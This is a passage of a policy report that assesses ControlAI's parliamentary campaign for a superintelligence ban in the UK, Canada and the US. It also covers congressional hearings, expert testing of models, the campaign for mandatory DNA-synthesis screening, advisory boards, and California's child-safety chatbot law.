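The published figures come from several dates and do not all count the same thing:

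| Date | UK lawmakers supporting the statement | Briefings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About a third of those met, or roughly 25 | More than 70 UK parliamentarians |
| December 2025 | More than 100 | |
| March 2026 | More than 110 | 279 lawmakers in all countries |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | More than 160 UK meetings |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | |

The last row comes from *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026), and the March figures come from Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI. García Martínez recalled that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win and that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50, when members began to introduce their colleagues. The figures for 2025 fit this account, with support growing by about 11 lawmakers a month between May and December. Between December and May 2026, it grew by only about five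 a month. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may have been true of speeches and questions in Parliament but not of signatures.

The success rate depends heavily on who is counted. By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. lgonza's evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, puts the rate a year later at 48.5%. ControlAI may have become more persuasive, but introductions from colleagues probably also led it to more sympathetic lawmakers. The later rate also excludes lawmakers who supported the campaign before having a meeting, while the earlier one may include them.

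Both rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting. Andrea says that ControlAI began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and lgonza calculates that its 125 supporters made up 8.9% of them. For another group planning to contact a whole parliament, 8.9% is a better guide than the 48.5%, which applies once a member agrees to talk.

Many supporters signed without being persuaded in a meeting. If ControlAI had held exactly 160 meetings, each with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, a 48.5% signing rate would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 supporters, more than a third of the total, would have signed by email or before their meeting started. The true number is probably higher than 47, because some meetings were follow-ups. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's UK subscribers, so most of these supporters probably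 signed because of a colleague, a direct request from ControlAI or a concern they already had.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

The House of Lords debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Fairfax opened the debate by asking the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to champion an international ban, and he thanked ControlAI for helping to prepare his speech. Baroness Ritchie said she understood from ControlAI's "helpful briefings" that nobody had a technical solution in sight.

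Two other speakers repeated ControlAI's talking points without mentioning the group. Baroness Foster told peers that developers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work, an example García Martínez had recommended the previous May. Both points were already in circulation, so the peers could have found them elsewhere. But together with the acknowledgements from Fairfax and Ritchie, the two speeches are good evidence that the briefings influenced what peers said.

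The debate is weaker evidence that ControlAI made these peers worry about AI in the first place. Fairfax said he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties and had raised it again two years before the debate. In his question to the government, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service. Other organisations had also briefed the speakers. One was the Institution of Engineering and Technology, which wanted a definition of safety that covers financial harm and mental health.

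The discussion also covered much more than superintelligence. Of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister, only Fairfax and Goldsmith explicitly called for a prohibition, although Baroness Cass agreed with almost everything Fairfax said. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Baroness Bennett thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and spoke mainly about power cuts and other infrastructure failures. Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry like the one led by the philosopher Mary Warnock in the 1980s, which produced a lasting limit on research with human embryos.

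Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most AI should be regulated where people use it and that a single bill covering everything would be very difficult. He mostly described existing policies, such as funding of up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He promised to write to peers whose questions he had not answered.

Three weeks later, Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He, too, thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd replied that Britain should aim to be a global leader in AI, and that this "is the way that will keep us safest of all" (Church Times). *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported her reply as a dismissal of the moratorium. One peer thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible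 in the short term, because President Trump would not regulate AI or help others to do so (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*).

Both were short debates on a question to the government, which do not end in a vote. ControlAI had helped get ministers to answer questions about superintelligence in public, but the ministers did not move closer to its position in their answers.

### An amendment and a bill

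In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru supported it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May, according to lgonza.

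Amending a government bill was a clever choice because the bill already had time set aside for it, so supporters needed only to change its contents. The shutdown power would also apply to emergencies unrelated to superintelligence, so an MP could support it out of concern about ordinary cyberattacks.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict work that leads towards superintelligence and require the government to seek a global ban. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or get round the human authorities responsible. During the January debate, the Conservative spokesman, Viscount Camrose, had complained that governments and companies had no agreed definition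 of human-level AI. Sobel's definition does not require measuring intelligence, but a regulator would still have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it.

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Foster and Goldsmith signed. But ControlAI's earlier statement asking for binding regulation had 93 supporters at Westminster by May, so some of them did not sign the letter asking for a ban.

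The government refused to support the bill. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Its second reading, the next stage, was due on 13 November. However, the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. If the government adopts them, ControlAI could reasonably claim some of the credit, though July's Hugging Face incident may also have contributed.

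### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns that sought support from politicians or voters in Britain. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones that used a variety of methods, and compared how quickly each recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that giving it more money was likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

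Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on a draft and supplied most of the data about itself. The authors disclosed this and invited criticism. They also published enough detail for readers to check the main comparison, which looks different when it counts only MPs:

| Campaign | Request | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Lawmakers per year for each parliamentary staff member |
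|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Sign the statement on superintelligence | 94 | about 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Support a climate and nature bill | 45 | about 35 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | Support a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, from 2005 | Sign a motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's total of 125 includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the remaining 93 are peers. ControlAI therefore won the support of about 47 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour and well below the People's Pledge. Peers' support has value because they can amend bills and hold debates, but a government can lose its majority only in the Commons.

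lgonza counts 16 months from December 2024, which means ControlAI recruited 94 lawmakers a year. But García Martínez began asking parliamentarians to support the statement in September 2024. Counting from then gives 20 months and a rate of 75 lawmakers a year.

lgonza's claim that ControlAI recruited more lawmakers per staff member than Zero Hour is also uncertain. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament. With two, it recruited about 22 lawmakers a year for each of them, fewer than ControlAI's 31. With one, it recruited about 45. Some of ControlAI's other staff, of whom it had between six and twelve, must have helped as well, for instance by running the tool that voters use to email their MPs.

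ControlAI had a harder task than most of the other campaigns, which worked on subjects that politicians already knew well. When the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public wanted a referendum and much of the press was sympathetic. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and was raising a danger that many members had never heard of. It still recruited MPs as quickly as Zero Hour, which is impressive under those conditions, though not a record.

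Signatures are also a poor measure of political success. The Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a motion, an easy step for them, but more than 100 organisations also joined its coalition and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI had no government bill after a similar period. lgonza acknowledges this gap and notes that many campaigns stall between winning support and changing the law.

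One possible reason is that ControlAI mostly met backbenchers, while companies met ministers, who decide which bills get most of Parliament's time. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. But many of those meetings may have been about investment or public contracts, so the count does not show how much companies influenced the government's position on superintelligence.

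lgonza accepts that some lawmakers might have reached the same views without a briefing, but argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because parliamentarians had spoken out in such numbers only in the UK. That is suggestive, but Britain also differed in other ways. It had hosted the Bletchley summit and set up a government institute to test advanced models, so its politicians had more reasons than most to take an interest.

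ControlAI could quite easily test how much its briefings influence lawmakers. It could randomly choose half of the lawmakers it has not yet approached, invite them in the spring, invite the rest in the autumn, and compare how often each group mentions superintelligence in Parliament over the summer. The effect could be much smaller than the success rate among lawmakers who accept a meeting, since Zelizer's briefings on veterans' bills won only about one extra supporter for every 20 legislators.

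### Briefings in Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, Germany and the United States. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. Andrea says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. If that is right, Canada is a better example than Britain of briefings leading to official action, because a committee has to use some of its limited time to hold a hearing.

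The witnesses could have been more varied. Andrea names seven: three people from ControlAI, two from the Future of Life Institute, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also campaigns against superintelligence, and the academic David Krueger. Others testified too, and Andrea had reason to list allies first. But when the group that asks for a hearing also supplies several of the witnesses, the committee risks hearing one view repeated without testing it against others.

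ControlAI says it has briefed "over 100 members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. According to lgonza's breakdown, only 18 of them were members, and the rest of the work was with staff at more than 90 offices. Staff draft bills and advise on votes, so briefing them is useful, but it does not necessarily persuade the members they work for.

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes an earlier effort in which Orpheus, an advocate writing under that name, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Knowledge in Congress was still patchy after that. García Martínez quotes another advocate who met at least five offices in December 2024 that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers. A short meeting can fill that kind of gap because it concerns a fact about the law rather than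 a forecast about technology.

### What Congress did after hearing from executives

Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. He proposed a new agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw those licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. The evening before, he had spoken at a private dinner for about 60 House members.

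The hearing had some influence on what senators proposed. That September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that included a licensing body. But both already favoured regulation, and Congress did not enact the framework. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous.

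Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues used a more private format, holding nine AI Insight Forums with more than 150 participants between September and December 2023. The first brought together Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer said everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The question was broad enough for both supporters of strict licensing and people who wanted only voluntary standards to say yes.

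The senators published their conclusions in May 2024. Their clearest request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, and they left most questions about regulation to the committees. Little legislation followed. The forums may have taught senators about AI, but hearing from many experts doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will produce a specific proposal.

Closed meetings also prevent outsiders from comparing what a company tells lawmakers with what it says or does elsewhere. At a public hearing, senators can question a witness on the record and return to the answers later, as they could with Altman's. This supports the 2026 calls for the heads of AI companies to testify under oath.

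Support for action can also fade. Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator lgonza found among the extinction statement's signatories. By 2024 he co-chaired the House task force on AI and doubted that Congress needed to crack down on advanced systems. POLITICO's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes him as saying that, beyond fear, he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". His colleague Jay Obernolte said more lawmakers were questioning the danger, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

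Lobbying may have contributed to this change, but Lieu's objection is also fair. A law has to forbid or require something, and legislators cannot tell from a general warning of extinction what that should be. ControlAI's later proposals, such as a power to shut down data centres, are easier to turn into law, even for people who doubt the warning.

### Who testifies

The mix of witnesses changed considerably between 2023 and 2024. Four hearings of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee dealt with the oversight of AI in general, and they had 13 witnesses in all:

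| Date | AI and technology companies | Academics | Former insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Gary Marcus | |
| 25 July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | |
| 12 September 2023 | Brad Smith (Microsoft), William Dally (Nvidia) | Woodrow Hartzog | |
| 17 September 2024 | | | Helen Toner, William Saunders, David Evan Harris, Margaret Mitchell |

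Five of the 13 witnesses came from companies, four were academics and four were former insiders. The former insiders were a former OpenAI board member and former employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Some of them also held academic or other jobs by then, but the senators had invited them for their inside knowledge. Executives were therefore a minority of the witnesses, although Altman's testimony attracted far more attention than the rest.

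None of the 13 represented a group that AI had harmed, such as workers or parents. Those groups tended to appear at hearings on narrower subjects. In January 2024 the same subcommittee heard from news publishers and broadcasters about AI's effect on journalism. In September 2025 another Judiciary subcommittee, chaired by Hawley, heard from parents who said chatbots had driven their children to suicide or self-harm. Six weeks later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

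A specific bill followed the parents' testimony within weeks, whereas the executives' warnings led to a framework and a request for research money. Persuasiveness alone doesn't explain the difference, because a ban on companion chatbots for children is a much smaller measure than a licensing system for frontier models, and both senators had campaigned on child safety online for years. But the parents could also describe a harm that had already happened and a product that had caused it, which is what Lieu found missing from warnings about frontier models.

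### Congress in September 2026

By September 2026, lawmakers also had a concrete case involving a frontier model, the Hugging Face attack. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and asked for answers by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He asked how the company had responded, and called its reported failure to add protections after discovering the attack "reckless". His letter, which followed the attack rather than a briefing, is one of the clearer examples of official attention to loss of control.

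Bernie Sanders' private briefing for senators on 16 September included no speaker from an AI company, whereas executives had drawn the most attention at the first Insight Forum. Senators therefore heard from people without a product to sell, but could not question the companies about their own safety measures.

Sanders and Greg Casar presented their bill to ban superintelligence a week after the briefing. IAPP had noted before the briefing that Sanders was reportedly planning such a bill, so the briefing cannot have given him the idea, though it may have helped him look for allies.

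ControlAI's part in the American bill is also unclear. Out-Law reported that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on bans like Sobel's, and Sobel introduced his bill only 15 days before Sanders and Casar presented theirs. The timing is consistent with a coordinated campaign, but it doesn't show who wrote the American bill. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the AI company employees who endorsed the American bill included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass because lawmakers had struggled to agree on even milder rules.

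Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified on 30 September, and the New York City Council held a hearing on 5 October. Both came after Sanders and Casar wrote their bill, so neither could have prompted it. Evidence that either later affected the bill would be new cosponsors or changes to the text that lawmakers linked to what they had heard.

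## How specialists from other fields have been involved

Engineers often can't judge alone whether an AI model they built is dangerous, so they need domain experts, meaning specialists in a field that AI affects, such as biosecurity, medicine or nuclear security. This assessment has to happen before an expert can tell a hearing that the model is dangerous. If a model answers a question about growing a virus, for example, a virologist may notice that the answer supplies the one step a novice would get wrong, while an engineer sees only what looks like textbook material. The engineer may also block a harmless question from a student.

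One expert's judgment is rarely enough, because experts can disagree. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had graded more than 1,800 of its models' replies to people in serious mental distress. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

Experts have very different amounts of power over what a company does. These five cases run roughly from the least power to the most:

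| Experts | Who chose them | What they can see | What they can publish | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN Secretary-General and General Assembly | Mainly published evidence | Findings, but no policy instructions | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, with an advisory panel that governments nominated | Mainly published evidence | Findings, but no policy recommendations | None |
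| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | What OpenAI shows them | Little about private advice | Advice only |
| US nuclear specialists testing Claude | US government | The model and secret weapons knowledge | Very little, for security reasons | None formally, but the company may act on the results |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | The company's safety tests | Little, since its proceedings are confidential | Can delay a release |

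### Testing models

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so an AI company cannot check a model's answers itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. Its specialists later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from those about topics such as nuclear medicine or power stations. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two kinds. In early tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. Anthropic then began using it on real conversations with Claude.

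The government employed these specialists, so Anthropic could not pick people who would go easy on it. But Anthropic published the figures itself, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test because of secrecy.

Anthropic had more control over a 2025 biological test of Claude Opus 4. Participants spent up to two days planning how to obtain a biological weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%. Each group had only about ten people. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out a serious danger and released the model with stricter safeguards.

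Anthropic chose the graders, paid them and decided what result would count as dangerous. The test still had more influence than most advice does, because the company had already published a policy linking such results to stronger protection. Readers could compare the result with the company's decision.

### Advice, public assessments and the right to block

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The eight members study subjects such as child development, mental health and how people use technology. OpenAI said some of them had already helped with parental controls, including the wording of alerts to parents whose child might be in distress. It also said it remained responsible for its decisions, so the council can only suggest changes.

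The British government, not a company, appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report and pays for its secretariat. However, the report depends on what companies and researchers have already disclosed. Time magazine reported that the US government supported the first edition, in 2025, but not the second.

The UN panel also lacks US support. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments can ignore either group's findings, and most frontier developers are under US jurisdiction.

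Only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of company directors, has the power to hold back a model. Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, chairs it, and the members have included a retired general who led the National Security Agency. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring on terms that included the committee's authority. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. The committee's members had backgrounds in computing, security, law and business. The virologists and clinicians who know most about particular harms could therefore inform the committee's decision to block a model, but had no vote in it.

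### The appeal for DNA screening

On 3 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined biologists in asking Congress to regulate companies that make DNA to order. A laboratory can send such a company a genetic sequence online and receive the DNA by post. This speeds up vaccine research, but scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from pieces of DNA.

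FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the full letter and lists its signatories. The signatories wanted the law to require companies to check whether a sequence is dangerous and whether the customer is legitimate before shipping an order. The same rules would cover machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. Companies would also have to keep records, because a person could order several pieces that look harmless separately and join them later.

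The letter's main organisers were two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week. The published list later included nearly 60 more, many of them university biologists.

Biologists had identified the weak point and worked out a remedy long before today's chatbots existed. Companies that make DNA formed a consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary screening, and the chair of its board signed the letter. So did David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In John Kingdon's terms, the specialists had a proposal ready, and the AI executives helped draw attention to the problem.

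The signatories wrote that AI now outperforms virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. They added that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. This made it easy for Sayash Kapoor, who argues that AI is a "normal" technology, to sign the same text as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

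The request would cost AI companies very little, since the duties would fall on firms that sell DNA. Some of those firms wanted the duties anyway. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies both signed the request. Responsible sellers already pay for screening and must compete with others that don't, so a law would remove their disadvantage. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support as one reason for the policy's momentum and regulatory capture as one of its risks. Capture would be a greater danger if established firms could shape the technical standards to keep out newcomers. The risk of capture is a weaker objection to screening itself, which biologists without a DNA company also support.

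Congress had a suitable bill before the letter appeared. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced it on 29 January, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to write mandatory rules for people who make and sell DNA or the machines that print it, according to a summary by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped the letter would help the bill pass.

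Three weeks after the letter was published, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted it in a letter to the head of the White House science office about the biological risks of AI. This is the clearest reference to the letter in official records. It is good evidence that the letter got attention, but not that it changed anyone's position.

In July the House of Representatives passed a weaker bill than the signatories had requested. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop voluntary screening standards with companies and universities. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* praises it for improving security "without new federal mandates". The bill would authorise $5 million a year for the work and went to a Senate committee on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. On 31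 August members of both parties introduced another House bill on DNA synthesis security, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists as referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The White House made some DNA screening compulsory on 5 November. Under the policy, people who receive federal money for life sciences may buy DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

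An earlier executive order had already required the policy, so the executives' letter cannot have prompted the White House to start work on it. The White House issued the policy 15 months after the order's deadline. The letter may have sped up its release, but so may Ossoff's questions or other pressure.

The policy also leaves open the route a malicious novice would most likely use. Such a person probably has no federal grant and could look for a supplier that serves only private customers and does not screen. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, which would narrow the gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), whose president signed the letter, wants Congress to cover all suppliers. By 12 November it was aiming for a law early in the next Congress, although the signatories had asked for one in the current session.

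This was a favourable test of what experts and executives can achieve together. They had a specific proposal, support in both parties and the backing of major firms in the industry that would have to comply. Five months later, they still had no mandatory law. The one binding rule applied to only part of the market and was already being prepared when they wrote. A proposal to limit AI models themselves would have to overcome much more opposition.

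### A trial with citizens and experts

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tried to find agreement among people who might disagree, whereas the DNA letter brought together people who already agreed. They also tried to use experts without letting them decide everything. They ran three trials in the United States, each producing rules for how AI assistants should handle one subject: medical advice, vaccines, or wars and conflicts. OpenAI supported the work through a programme on democratic input to AI.

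Each trial took about two weeks. First, 250 or 300 people read about the subject, wrote their views online and voted on one another's. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so software estimated how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't read.

The researchers then picked out the answers with the broadest support, scoring each by its support in the group that liked it least. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with one answer, while 64% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree with another. If the groups are the same size, the first answer has the higher average, 65% to 62%, but the second ranks higher because its lowest score is 60% rather than 40%. This method favours common ground, but it can discard a good idea that one group dislikes.

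GPT-4 turned the winning answers into draft rules, and the organisers chose which to keep. Experts, including doctors, medical researchers, AI policy specialists and UN staff, suggested corrections and pointed out cases the draft had missed. A second group of 250 or 300 citizens commented on the revised draft, and about 1,000 others voted on the final version.

| Subject | Participants | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
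|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The result on vaccines is the most impressive, since Americans disagree sharply about them. Support was at least 72% among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The cost was also low, at about $6 to $8 per participant, while a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. However, the $6 to $8 covers only recruitment, not the organisers' time, the software or any payment to experts.

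Public support for the rules was high, but Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of the rules' quality. They also did not compare support with and without the experts' changes. In the medical rules, 81% supported having the assistant make clear that it is not a doctor. Only 64% supported a more technical rule, which ranked medical sources with professional guidelines first and a doctor's opinion last. A doctor might consider both rules equally important.

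The organisers had more influence than the citizens or the experts. They wrote the background material, selected the draft rules and decided which corrections to accept. They also found the experts through their personal networks, which is quick but may leave out people who would have challenged the plan. A company that adopted the method could reduce this problem by letting an independent body choose the experts and by publishing every suggestion with the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

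Konya and colleagues described the trials as a proof of concept and did not report that any company had adopted the rules. OpenAI had said from the start that projects in the programme would not bind its decisions. In 2025 it did change parts of its published guidelines for model behaviour after a separate survey of about 1,000 people, but it decided which suggestions to accept.

### Whether advice changes decisions

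Critics argue that expert panels lend companies credibility without influencing them. A company can advertise a professor's name while keeping the professor's advice private, and advisers who have promised confidentiality cannot easily reveal that the company ignored their advice. Defenders reply that advisers see plans early, when changes are easy to make, and that improving a product with hundreds of millions of users is worthwhile even if the advisers have no veto.

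The best way to test these arguments is to compare the advice a company received with what it then did. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, isn't a frontier AI developer, but its AI ethics board left an unusually clear record. In 2019 the board published a report advising against facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop them anyway. The board objected in public, Axon paused the project within days, and nine members resigned.

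The same board's record is therefore evidence for both sides. In 2019 its advice alone was enough to persuade Axon, which had less to lose by following it. In 2022 Axon overrode the board's private vote and changed course only after a public dispute, which suggests that the freedom to publish gave the board more power than its votes did.

The effect of OpenAI's well-being council is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that its members had unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had intended to go ahead anyway. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The advisers may have helped to stop it, but employees and investors had also objected. The public learned of the council's view from the press, months after OpenAI had publicized the council.

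## Company dealings with civil-society groups

A civil-society group that works with an AI company can contribute members and public trust, as well as the knowledge an expert adviser would provide. In return, companies can offer money, access to their products and executives, and technical knowledge that few charities can afford. OpenAI formed an alliance with Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families. Describing what the company gained, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the group had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

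A group that accepts a company's help may lose some of the trust that made it useful. Journalists mostly report on these arrangements when someone objects, so the documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show what can happen but not how often.

### A child-safety law in California

In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a California bill that would have made companies meet basic safety requirements before offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

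Common Sense then planned to put new rules directly to voters, and OpenAI proposed a rival measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely matched existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said competing measures would confuse voters. OpenAI accepted stricter rules than it had proposed, and Common Sense dropped its plan to let families sue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

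Other child-safety groups disliked the measure's terms and how Steyer had negotiated them. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense. Bennett's organisation and another group warned lawmakers that the measure covered only "severe harms" and could leave out emotional distress. They also feared that it would be hard to strengthen, since any later change would need approval from two-thirds of the legislature (LAist, *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country. In March a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. By then its backers had put it on hold and were negotiating with the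 legislature.

On 31 August the legislature passed a different bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The ballot terms in the table come from Common Sense Media's joint announcement (2026), and most of the law's terms come from the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

| | Joint ballot measure | Adam's Law |
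|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Required | Required |
| Independent audits | Required, with reports to the attorney general | Required, with reports to the attorney general |
| Advertising | None aimed at children | Strict limits on targeted advertising |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, and families can sue over some violations |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the legislature | Ordinary legislation |

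Adam's Law resolved two of the critics' main objections. The industry broadly opposed the bill in April, when one of Raine's parents went to Sacramento to support it, ArcaMax reported. OpenAI endorsed it in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August. Lawmakers had amended the bill that day, partly to narrow when families could sue. Sam Altman had tried to speak to Newsom that week, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. The timing suggests that the amendment made the bill easier for OpenAI to support, but not that OpenAI obtained the amendment.

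The alliance may still have helped. OpenAI had already publicly accepted age checks and audits, which made it awkward to oppose them in a bill. *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (O’Leary, 2026) presented the bill as building on the joint measure. The bill hardly needed the company's support in the legislature, where it passed by 39 to 0 and 64 to 4. Newsom's signature was less certain because he had vetoed AB 1064 a year earlier. He signed Adam's Law on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) described support for it as broader than for a social-media law that Newsom signed the same day.

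### Work with unions and churches

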